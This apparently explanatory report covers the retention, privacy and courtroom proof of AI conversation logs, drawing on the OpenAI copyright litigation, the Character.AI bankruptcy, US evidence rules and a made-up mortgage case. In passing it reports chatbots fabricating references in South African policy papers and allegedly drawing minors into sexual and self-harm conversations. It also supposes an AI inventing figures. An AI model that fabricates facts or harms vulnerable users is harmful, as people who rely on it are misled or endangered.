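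| An employee edits an AI draft and emails it to a member of the public or a client | The retention schedule for emails applies; the draft may be short-lived or not a record | The firm must keep the email if it concerns its business; the draft may not be a record |
| A chatbot answers a member of the public or a customer | Likely a record if the agency captures the answer and uses it for official business | A communication that the firm should keep |
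| An AI flags an employee's emails, and the organisation investigates | The captured log is a record | Probably a record, as evidence of supervision |
| An employee relies on an answer but never saves it | Reliance suggests a record; storage only by the vendor suggests otherwise | Unsettled; it may depend on whether the chat is a communication |

Suppose a financial adviser asks an AI assistant whether a fund suits a retired client, then emails the client a recommendation in the assistant's words. The firm must keep the email, but it is uncertain whether it must also keep the chat. If the firm's chatbot had sent the same words directly to the client, the firm would have to keep them as a communication. The AI's contribution is nearly identical in both cases, but evidence of it is much more likely to survive in the second.

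The communications test is easier to apply at the time, because a firm knows when it has sent a message to a customer, while an agency may not learn until months later that an answer influenced a decision. But AI often contributes during private preparation, before anyone sends anything, and the federal test suits that stage better if officials apply it honestly.

Neither test generally requires the final document to show that AI wrote it. The adviser's email could stay in the firm's archive for three years under the adviser's name, with nothing in it to suggest that an AI made the recommendation. The client would need the chat to show that, and the firm might have lawfully deleted it.

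## Privacy, deletion and litigation holds

If the adviser's firm were in the EU, data-protection law might even have obliged it to delete the chat.

Whole conversations make the best evidence of AI involvement, because a reply can mislead without the request that produced it. Keeping every conversation indefinitely would be the safest policy for evidence, since nobody can predict which one someone will later dispute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids this for personal data, which prompt logs nearly always contain. A log usually identifies the user and often other people, for example when a manager pastes in an applicant's CV. Under Article 5, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes, may hold no more than those purposes require, and must delete or anonymise it once it is no longer needed for them.

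The conflict between deleting data and preserving evidence is sharpest before a dispute begins. Once someone has made a claim, Article 17 lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs to bring or defend a legal case. Before then, the possibility of a future dispute is a weak purpose for keeping data, because it would justify keeping every conversation forever. A firm has a much better argument if it can name the kind of claim it expects, who could bring it, and the deadline for bringing it.

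### How long a duty to log justifies keeping data

Storing personal data requires one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a legal obligation. When the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027, a retailer with a high-risk hiring system can use this ground to keep its logs for the required six months. The ground covers only what the duty requires, so it would not justify storing the same manager's chats about holiday dates. The engineering firm behind the flood report has no such duty for its office assistant, so it would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the log.

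The retailer needs a further reason to keep a log for longer than the law requires, and the time limits for legal claims can provide one. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act normally gives a rejected applicant two months to claim compensation in writing, and the applicant then has three months to sue. A German retailer would struggle to justify keeping every applicant's full log for five years. In France, the Labour Code allows claims for five years after the discrimination is discovered, so a French retailer using the same system could justify keeping logs for much longer, at least the parts that such a claim would depend on.

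The GDPR can also help the rejected applicant get evidence. The AI Act gives them no access to the log, but Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data, which could include the system's assessment of them. Under Article 18, they can ask the retailer to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. The retailer has to receive both requests before it deletes the data.

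Under Article 6 of the GDPR, only EU or member state law can create a legal obligation that justifies processing personal data. An American court order does not qualify by itself, which became a practical problem for OpenAI in 2025.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers joined later. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past outputs, which could show how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these outputs.

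The court at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts asking the company in January whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it had taken such steps or would do so without an order, so on 13 May Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

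Deleted chats matter to such a case because users may not delete at random. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 chats reproduce a newspaper article, and that users delete half of those 100 but only a tenth of the rest. That leaves 50 such chats among 8,960, so the apparent rate drops from 1% to about 0.56%. The publishers would have needed some of the deleted chats to find out whether the real logs had this bias.

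As well as ordinary chats, the order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*).

In a letter dated 14 May, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. Wang denied the request two days later. In June the company took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein, writing that it had to abandon its promise to let users control whether it kept their conversations (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). Stein told it to continue preserving the logs, as Law360 (2025) reported.

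Users also objected. Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked on 16 May to join the case to oppose the order, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*. Another user, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang turned both down, and told Hunt that a private company keeping certain data for a lawsuit is not a surveillance programme. That is a fair answer to the charge of surveillance, but it does not address the complaint that people had typed private things into temporary chats because OpenAI had promised to delete them.

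The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI returned to its usual deletion periods for new data but had to keep what it had already set aside. That material would have been of little use in an everyday dispute about AI involvement. If a student deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI may still have held a copy for the lawsuit, but neither the student nor a teacher could get it simply by asking.

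### Twenty million conversations, and then 88 million more

By then the dispute had moved from what OpenAI had to keep to what it had to hand over. The publishers originally asked for 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that OpenAI had proposed the smaller number but wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

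On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, after removing details that identified users. She reasoned that even conversations without newspaper text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. She declined to reconsider on 2 December, and MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) notes that the authors suing it in a related class action were to receive the same logs. A company that has prepared logs for one opponent will find it harder to refuse them to the next.

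Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards the court relied on: a sample of 20 million chats instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting lawyers' use of the chats. Stein also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, he considered the privacy interests weaker because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI.

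Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people concerned, and doubted that anonymisation would protect them. That doubt is reasonable because a long chat about someone's illness, job and town may identify them without a name. But the protective order reduces the risk by limiting what the lawyers can do with the chats. The alternative was to let OpenAI, the defendant, choose which of its own records were relevant.

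The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). It therefore seems to omit the conversations at the centre of the 2025 dispute, and it cannot correct for any bias that deletion introduced. The sample can still help estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. It would be almost useless for tracing one disputed essay, because it contains only 20 million of at least 10 billion conversations, or at most one in 500, and they are no longer linked to users.

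Removing too much can also make a sample unfit for its purpose. According to Сизов's article, the court considered the version OpenAI produced so heavily redacted that it was unusable.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. They may therefore be better evidence of copying than later chats. Wang told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details, in light of her rulings on the first sample.

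In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it misled the court about its ability to search its systems and that it deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable (CADE Project, *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*, 2026). MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* quotes an earlier letter that blamed the unsearchable conversations on compression of the logs. If that is right, a company can keep every conversation and still be unable to find the relevant ones. Wang asked for a briefing schedule on the motion, which appears to be pending. When Rijo (2026) described the case in early November in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers were also waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial.

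### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

OpenAI could still protect the chats it had to keep, but when a company fails, its stored conversations may pass to an owner that the users never chose. Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

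The users had reason to think their chats were private. In a court filing, the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office quoted the chatbot's answer to a question about sharing conversations: "Not without your explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The office called the company's actual privacy policy ambiguous and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. The court agreed, and *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the data-privacy expert Lucy Thompson was selected.

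On 16 November the company filed a contract to sell the platform to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent. The seller's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that.

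A coalition of 42 attorneys general filed an objection a week later. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat is linked to a profile and to data such as an IP address, and some users also have risk scores. The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell the chats again, although Character.AI's policy had told users it did not sell personal information for money. The coalition wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data, and to include conditions that protect users.

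Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that accounts and associated data belonging to users under 18 would not transfer. The court has not yet decided whether to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to close the deal around the end of the month.

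Excluding minors meets one of the coalition's main demands, though the transferred data could still include records of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. For adults, the company offers the buyer's stated commitment to high privacy standards, which is much weaker than a condition in a court order.

The sale could also affect which evidence survives. Parents and lawmakers have alleged that the chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm, and the chats are the best evidence of what the chatbots wrote. The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to the under-18 chats that stay behind. If it deleted them all to protect children's privacy, some families could lose the proof they need, so anyone with a possible claim would be wise to request a litigation hold before the sale closes. The adult chats should survive, but the November contract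 requires the court to find that the buyer is not liable for interactions before closing, which leaves the buyer little legal reason of its own to keep chats from that period.

### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

Some AI providers offer approved business customers *zero data retention*, which means the provider stores neither the request nor the answer once it has returned the answer. A business can use this to try to keep its conversations out of somebody else's lawsuit or bankruptcy. Such contracts often have exceptions, for example where the law requires storage or the provider suspects abuse, and they may not cover product features that need saved data to work.

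OpenAI told customers in 2025 that the preservation order did not affect API customers with these contracts. The order covered logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had no logs of these customers' content.

Suppose the engineering firm's assistant runs on a model under such a contract. If the firm logs the prompts and replies itself, it holds the only copy. If it doesn't, the content is lost when the employee closes the window, and the best remaining evidence is whatever the employee saved. The provider will normally have billing data, which might show that the firm's account used the model at 10:14 on 3 March and roughly how much text the model produced. This data would support a claim that somebody used AI that morning, but not that the AI wrote section 3.

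The contract also removes a useful check on the firm. With ordinary retention, the town council could ask for the provider's copy, at least through a court, and compare it with the firm's. Under zero retention, only the firm has the log, and it also has the most to lose from it. An outside time-stamp would reveal later changes to the firm's log, but not an exchange the firm never logged.

If the vendor of a high-risk system has a zero-retention contract with its model supplier, the vendor has to arrange its own logging, because the supplier will have no records to give an authority that asks for them. Watermarks still work under such a contract, but past outputs can't be searched because the supplier hasn't kept them.

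### Keeping proof with less data

An organisation that runs its own log can store less and still keep some of its evidence. Each way of doing this makes some later question impossible to answer, so the organisation should first decide which questions it expects to face.

The firm could store a hash of each prompt and reply instead of the text, as the library by Ojewale and colleagues does. If the employee produces an exact copy of the chat in November and its hash matches the one stored in March, the copy is the text that the firm hashed. A hash cannot restore lost text, so if nobody kept the chat, the firm can prove only that an exchange took place. This favors whoever holds the text. An employee can produce the chat and have it confirmed if it shows harmless grammar corrections, or say that it is lost if it shows the AI inventing river levels.

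Hashing also may not hide text that is easy to guess. If the hidden reply is "Reject applicant 240" and there were 300 applicants, anyone with the log can hash all 300 possible sentences and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this, but the firm must keep that value safe, because without it nobody can check a saved chat against the log.

A firm can also store identity and content separately. The log might attribute a conversation to "user 7f3", while another department keeps the list that links 7f3 to a name. Under the GDPR this is pseudonymisation, and the log remains personal data for a firm that can still make the link. If the firm deletes the list after a year, it can still show that its assistant drafted section 3, but not who asked for the draft or who should explain it. The conversation may identify the person anyway, for example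 if it begins "As head of hydrology, I need…".

The firm could also delete different fields at different times. The periods below are invented.

| Field | Kept for | What the log can no longer prove afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved sources | 6 months | What the employee asked for, and whether a wrong figure was already in the spreadsheet |
| Full output | 1 year | Which words the AI supplied, unless someone still has an exact copy |
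| User's identity | 2 years | Whose account made the request |
| Time, model version and hash of the output | 6 years | That the assistant was used at all |

If a resident complained after eight months, the firm could still answer questions about the AI's words, but not about the source of a wrong river level. After three years, it could identify the model it had used and verify a saved copy of the draft. The schedule needs a way to pause deletion for one document when a dispute begins. Without it, the firm may lose the relevant entry or have to freeze the whole log, as OpenAI did.

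The last design keeps the full text but restricts who can read it. The firm might encrypt the log, allow access only for a named complaint or an authority's request, require two people to approve each access, and record it in a separate log. If decryption required two keys, the firm could give one to an outside lawyer so that no manager could browse the conversations alone. This design preserves all the evidence unless somebody loses a key, but it makes some of the evidence hard to use. If each request has to name a particular conversation, nobody can search the whole log for the flood figures, so the firm cannot use the log to support a claim that its assistant had no part in them.

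Of the four, restricted access preserves the most evidence and carries the greatest privacy risk, because the text still exists. The firm's access rules bind its own staff, but a court can order disclosure despite them, and a buyer in a bankruptcy may not have to follow them. A restricted log therefore needs a deletion date as much as an unrestricted one does. A firm that expects complaints within a year could sensibly keep the restricted full text for that year and only the time, model version and hash after that.

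## Proving AI involvement in a dispute

When an organisation deletes some fields of a log and keeps others, the parties to a later dispute have to rely on the fields that remain. In an invented case, an American bank writes to a customer on 4 November 2025 to refuse her a mortgage. The only reason in the letter is that her monthly debts are 52% of her income, above the bank's limit of 45%. A year later she sues, saying that the true figure is 40% and that an AI must have made up the 52%.

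Her debts are $2,080 a month. She earns $4,000 from her main job and $1,200 from a second, so the correct ratio is

2,080 ÷ (4,000 + 1,200) = 40%

Without the second job, the ratio is 2,080 ÷ 4,000, or 52%. The letter is therefore wrong, and it is easy to guess the likely mistake, but not who or what made it.

The bank's loan officers write letters with an AI assistant from an outside vendor. In November 2026, the bank still has the loan file, every saved version of the letter, and the assistant's event log, which contains times, accounts and a hash of each reply. The bank deleted the prompts and replies themselves after 180 days.

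### What the bank's records establish

In the table, "proved" means that a record shows the answer directly and a second source confirms it. "Supported" means that the answer is likely but another explanation is still possible, and "unproved" means that the records are not enough to determine the answer.

| Question | Answer | Status | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a model draft the letter? | Yes, at 10:05 on 3 November 2025 | Proved | Log entry, and a saved version with the same hash |
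| Which version of the model? | Probably the October build | Supported | Product name in the log; vendor's release notes |
| What did the AI write? | All of version 1, including "52%" | Proved | Version 1 and the logged hash |
| Did the AI cause the mistake? | Unknown | Unproved | None, since the prompt is gone |
| What did a person change? | The greeting and a phone number | Proved | Versions 1 and 2; the customer's copy |
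| Who approved the letter? | A compliance reviewer | Proved | Approval entry; the reviewer confirms it |
| Did the reviewer check the figure? | Probably not | Supported | The loan system shows no visit to the pay statements |
| What did the letter tell the customer? | The 52% figure, and nothing about AI | Proved | The customer's copy and the bank's copy |
| Are the assistant's records complete? | Probably | Supported | Unbroken entry numbers; vendor's invoice |
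| Did the loan officer use any other AI? | Unknown | Unproved | None |

The answer in the third row depends mainly on the hash. The log doesn't contain the assistant's reply, but it does contain a hash of it, which matches the hash of version 1 of the letter. If the officer had edited the reply before first saving it, the hashes would not match, and the answer would drop to "supported". An outside company also time-stamps the log every night, so the bank could not have rewritten the entry undetected after the customer sued.

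The model version is less certain because the log stores only the product's name. According to the vendor's release notes, every customer had the October build by 28 October, but the vendor began moving some customers to a new build on 1 November. The vendor could identify the version from its deployment records, if it still has them.

The hardest question is where the mistake came from. The assistant may have read the loan file and missed the second job, or the officer may have typed "income 4,000" into the prompt. The officer entered the refusal in the loan system at 09:40, and the assistant wrote the draft 25 minutes later, so the draft did not cause the refusal. The entry gives the reason as "debt-to-income ratio" but includes no figure. The officer may have made the mistake before opening the assistant, or used another AI to do the calculation.

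The bank could try to reproduce the error by giving the same loan file to the same build 20 times. If the assistant left out the second job 18 times, this would support the theory that the AI caused the mistake, but would not prove it, because nobody knows what the original prompt contained.

These labels are stricter than the standard in most American civil cases, where the party with the burden of proof only has to show that its version is more likely than not, so a court could accept a "supported" answer. The customer may not even need to prove that AI was involved. Under Regulation B, a federal lending rule, a bank that refuses credit has to give the main reasons in its notice or on request, and it is responsible for a wrong reason whether a person or a program wrote it. AI involvement matters more for what happens next, because if the assistant routinely ignores second jobs, other customers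 may have received the same false figure, and the bank may have a claim against the vendor.

### Getting the log into an American court

Before a federal court considers what a log proves, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that the log is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the item genuine. An employee who runs the bank's logging system could describe how the software writes entries and how the bank exported them. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate a record by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

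Since December 2017, a written certificate has often been able to replace that employee's testimony. Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, explains the two rules that allow this:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic process or system generates, such as the contents of a website or a security system's list of people entering and leaving. The bank could use it for the assistant's log.
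- **Rule 902(14)** covers digital copies of data from a device or system, such as a phone or hard drive. The bank could use it for a copy of the officer's laptop, usually by showing that the copy and the original have the same hash.

A qualified person must sign the certificate, and the other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge it. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* describes the rules as combining Rule 901(b)(9) with the older procedure for certifying business records. They mainly save the cost of bringing a technician to court to confirm something nobody seriously disputes.

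Entries that people write raise a separate problem, hearsay, which is broadly an out-of-court statement offered to prove its content is true. If the reviewer typed "figures checked" with the approval, the bank would probably need the exception for routine business records to use that note to prove that the reviewer checked the figures. The customer could use the note against the bank more easily, because the hearsay rule generally doesn't exclude an opponent's own statements.

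### A genuine log of a false statement

A certificate can establish that the log is genuine and that the assistant produced the words "52%", but not that the customer's ratio was 52%. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, includes a draft note making the same distinction: Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability.

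Both sides in the mortgage case might offer the same log entry for opposite purposes. The customer wants to show where the false figure came from, so she needs the entry to be genuine but doesn't need the AI to have been right. If the bank offers the entry to show that she was too deeply in debt, the main issue is whether the AI was accurate. Here the pay statements settle that issue, since anyone can use them to repeat the division.

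The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) makes the distinction between authenticity and reliability harder to see, because it refers to an "accurate result" in a rule about authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo that considered this criticism, written by the committee's reporter, the academic who prepares its drafts. The memo warned that repealing the provision could cause trouble for simple machine-generated evidence. Audit logs are the kind of evidence that might be affected, since nobody needs an expert to explain a time-stamp.

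### Proposed Rule 707

Some AI outputs are much harder to check than a ratio. Suppose the bank also has a model that predicted a 31% chance that the customer would default, and offers this prediction to defend the refusal. If an expert on credit risk relies on the prediction in testimony, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. If a loan officer who only ran the model reads the number aloud, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies, and the jury might hear the prediction without any test of the model.

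Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version that the committee published for comment in August 2025 would hold "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Furman reports that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

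The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new text applies to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, courts should also review which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A bank that had deleted the data behind its 31% prediction could have more trouble getting the prediction admitted.

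None of this is law as of December 2026. In May, the committee chose not to publish the new draft for comment, and Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

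The gap seems worth closing, because a party should not be able to avoid questions about reliability by not calling an expert. But the delay makes little difference to disputes about AI involvement, because the rule concerns whether an AI's conclusion is reliable enough to use. Proving where the bank's letter came from depends on ordinary logs and saved files.

### If the customer calls the records fake

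The customer might instead allege that the bank used AI to fabricate version 1 of the letter after she sued. The committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) addresses such accusations. People usually discuss it in connection with deepfake videos, but its definition of generative AI includes text. The customer would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the bank had fabricated the document. The bank would then have to convince the judge that the document was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

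*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter has suggested could support such a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent time-stamps, the absence of the original file, and gaps in the record of who held it. Most of these facts concern the file's history rather than its appearance. The bank's outside time-stamp would be a strong reply, because a letter fabricated in November 2026 could not match a hash the bank had sealed a year earlier.

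The committee decided in May that it did not need to amend Rule 901 yet. One reason was a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Brinsa reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That is a good reason to wait, but it is a weak measure of how many fakes reach court, because judges could report only those that someone had challenged. The survey question also did not cover text or logs.

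### When a record is missing

The bank no longer has the prompt, which is the one record that might explain the 52%. What a federal court can do about this depends on why it is missing. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015, applies to electronic information if three conditions are met:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one.
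2. The information is lost because the party did not take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore it or replace it through further requests for evidence.

If the loss of information harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It can go further only if it finds that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. The court can then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case by ruling against that party.

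**The record never existed.** Suppose the bank's assistant had never stored prompts, or the officer had used a private chatbot with its history switched off. Rule 37(e) would not apply, because the bank has not lost anything and the rule creates no duty to record. The customer would have to rely on another law that required the bank to create the record.

The bank deleted the prompt from 3 November 2025 on schedule when it reached its 180-day limit on 2 May 2026, six months before the lawsuit. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (US District Court for the District of Arizona, 2022), the judge, who had chaired the civil rules committee when it revised Rule 37(e), explained that losing evidence is wrongful only if the party had a duty to preserve it at the time. If the customer had not complained before May, the bank would probably face no penalty under the rule. But if her lawyer had threatened to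 sue in March, the bank should have paused the deletion, and the fact that its software deleted the prompt automatically would be a poor excuse.

Regulation B separately requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application until 25 months after they tell the applicant of the decision. This duty could well cover a prompt that asked the assistant to calculate the ratio before the refusal, but it may not cover one that only asked for a letter afterward. Even if the deletion broke Regulation B, it would not automatically violate Rule 37(e), because under the official note to that rule, a duty to keep information for another purpose is not necessarily a duty to keep it for the lawsuit.

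**Someone destroyed the record after the duty to preserve it began.** Suppose the officer wipes the saved versions of the letter a week after the bank receives the lawsuit. If the bank can restore them from a backup, Rule 37(e) offers no remedy. If it can't, the result depends on intent. In *Borum v. Brentwood Village, LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019), an employee of One DC, a plaintiff organisation, deleted relevant files after the suit began. The defendants wanted the court to dismiss One DC from the case. The court did not find that One DC had meant to deprive them of the evidence, so it awarded only some fees and costs.

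Allman (2024) describes the required state of mind as "specific intent". According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several federal appeals courts let judges draw an unfavourable conclusion from mere negligence before 2015. The 2015 revision ended this for electronic information but not for physical evidence. The bank might therefore face a harsher rule if the officer carelessly shredded the only printout of the AI's draft than if the officer carelessly deleted the file.

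The higher standard is reasonable because evidence lost by accident could have helped either side. But it also gives an officer who deleted a chat a strong reason to deny intending to hide it. A customer will seldom find a message admitting that intent, and will usually have to argue from the timing of the deletion, what else the officer deleted, and whether the officer had read the instruction to preserve.

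### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a rule on missing evidence that applies regardless of intent. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants will sue under the national laws, so they need to check the law in force where they bring the case.

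The Directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial harm, so it would not help a European customer who received the bank's letter. It would cover a patient who fell ill after following an AI health app's instructions to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine.

Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, but the court must protect trade secrets. The patient's conversation logs would be an obvious request. If the company fails to disclose them, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app was defective. The patient would still have to prove the injury and its link to the defect, although the court can presume that link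 too if the injury is typical of such a defect. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

This gives companies a much stronger reason to produce their logs than Rule 37(e) does, but the words "at its disposal" limit it. A log that the company lawfully deleted before anyone complained is arguably no longer at its disposal, so deleting logs early might still help the company.

Another presumption reduces that advantage. A court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Directive's preamble mentions products that lack a means of logging their operation when the law requires one. Once the EU AI Act's logging duties begin, a vendor of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk could lose on the question of defect because it left out the log.

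### The South African white paper

Investigators may have to work without any AI logs. In April 2026 the news site News24 told South Africa's Department of Home Affairs about made-up sources in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees that the Cabinet had recently approved, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026) reports that News24 found problems with 102 of the white paper's 148 references. Days earlier, another minister had withdrawn the country's draft national AI policy because its reference list also contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

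The Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* announced that the department had suspended a chief director and a director as a precaution. The department appointed one law firm to manage the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022. It also promised to include AI checks and declarations in its approval process. The department described the start date as the day the first large language model became available to the public. Other models were available earlier, but the date is a sensible starting point because OpenAI released ChatGPT that day.

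The department withdrew the reference list but stood by the rest of the paper. It inferred that someone had generated the list and attached it afterwards, because the text never cites the references. That inference is reasonable, but the document would look the same if an AI had written both the text and the list without connecting them, or if an editor had removed the citations from the text. The department made a better argument by pointing to the consultations behind the policies. Minutes and submissions from those consultations could show that the policies came from people, even if an AI later wrote some of the sentences.

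The 102 false references in the list are strong evidence of AI use. A person could have invented them, but they look much more like the unchecked output of a chatbot. They do not identify the chatbot or the person who used it. The official who added the list might have copied it from a consultant's report or another document, without using AI or knowing that anyone had.

Without prompts or AI logs, investigators could still look for:

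- earlier versions of the white paper, to find when the list first appeared and whose account added it;
- emails with drafts attached, which would give dates that the author could not easily change;
- the same false titles in other documents, which might reveal where the list came from;
- network records and software invoices, which could show that an official had access to a chatbot;
- the officials' own accounts of how they found each source.

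These records could support a finding that a particular official added AI-made references on a particular day, but they are unlikely to show how much of the main text an AI wrote. The wider review has the same weakness, because checking references will expose documents with invented sources but could miss a policy paper that a chatbot drafted in 2024 with genuine ones. If the review finds five bad papers, that number will be a minimum for the department's use of AI, not an estimate of it.

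### Does no record of AI use show no AI use?

The bank's officer might argue that nobody has found any trace of a second chatbot, so there was none. How good this argument is depends on how likely a second chatbot was to leave a trace that survived. If p is the probability of AI use before anyone looks, and c is the chance that AI use would have left a record that investigators could still find, then

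P(AI | no record) = p × (1 − c) ÷ (p × (1 − c) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that investigators never mistake something else for a record of AI use. Starting from even odds, it gives these results:

| Chance that AI use would leave a findable record | Chance that AI was used, if there is no record |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

The first row might describe the bank's own assistant, which logs every request and whose entry numbers have no gaps. If the log had no entry for the letter, that would be good evidence that the officer wrote it without that assistant. The last row is closer to a chatbot on the officer's phone. A search of the bank's systems would barely change the odds, because it would probably find nothing whether or not the officer used the chatbot.

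A record that existed and then disappeared calls for a different calculation. Suppose that officers who used a private chatbot wipe their browser history before an investigation 30% of the time, and officers who didn't do so 5% of the time. From even odds, a wiped history raises the probability of AI use to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

If a bank's computers wipe every browser history each Friday, the history will be missing whether or not anyone used AI, so its absence proves nothing. Investigators need to know the normal deletion schedule before they treat a gap as suspicious.

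An officer who worked without a second chatbot can offer better evidence than a search that found nothing. A dated worksheet in the officer's handwriting, showing $2,080 divided by $4,000 and omitting the second job, would make it much more likely that the officer made the mistake and passed it to the assistant. It would not rule out the possibility that a chatbot suggested the calculation.
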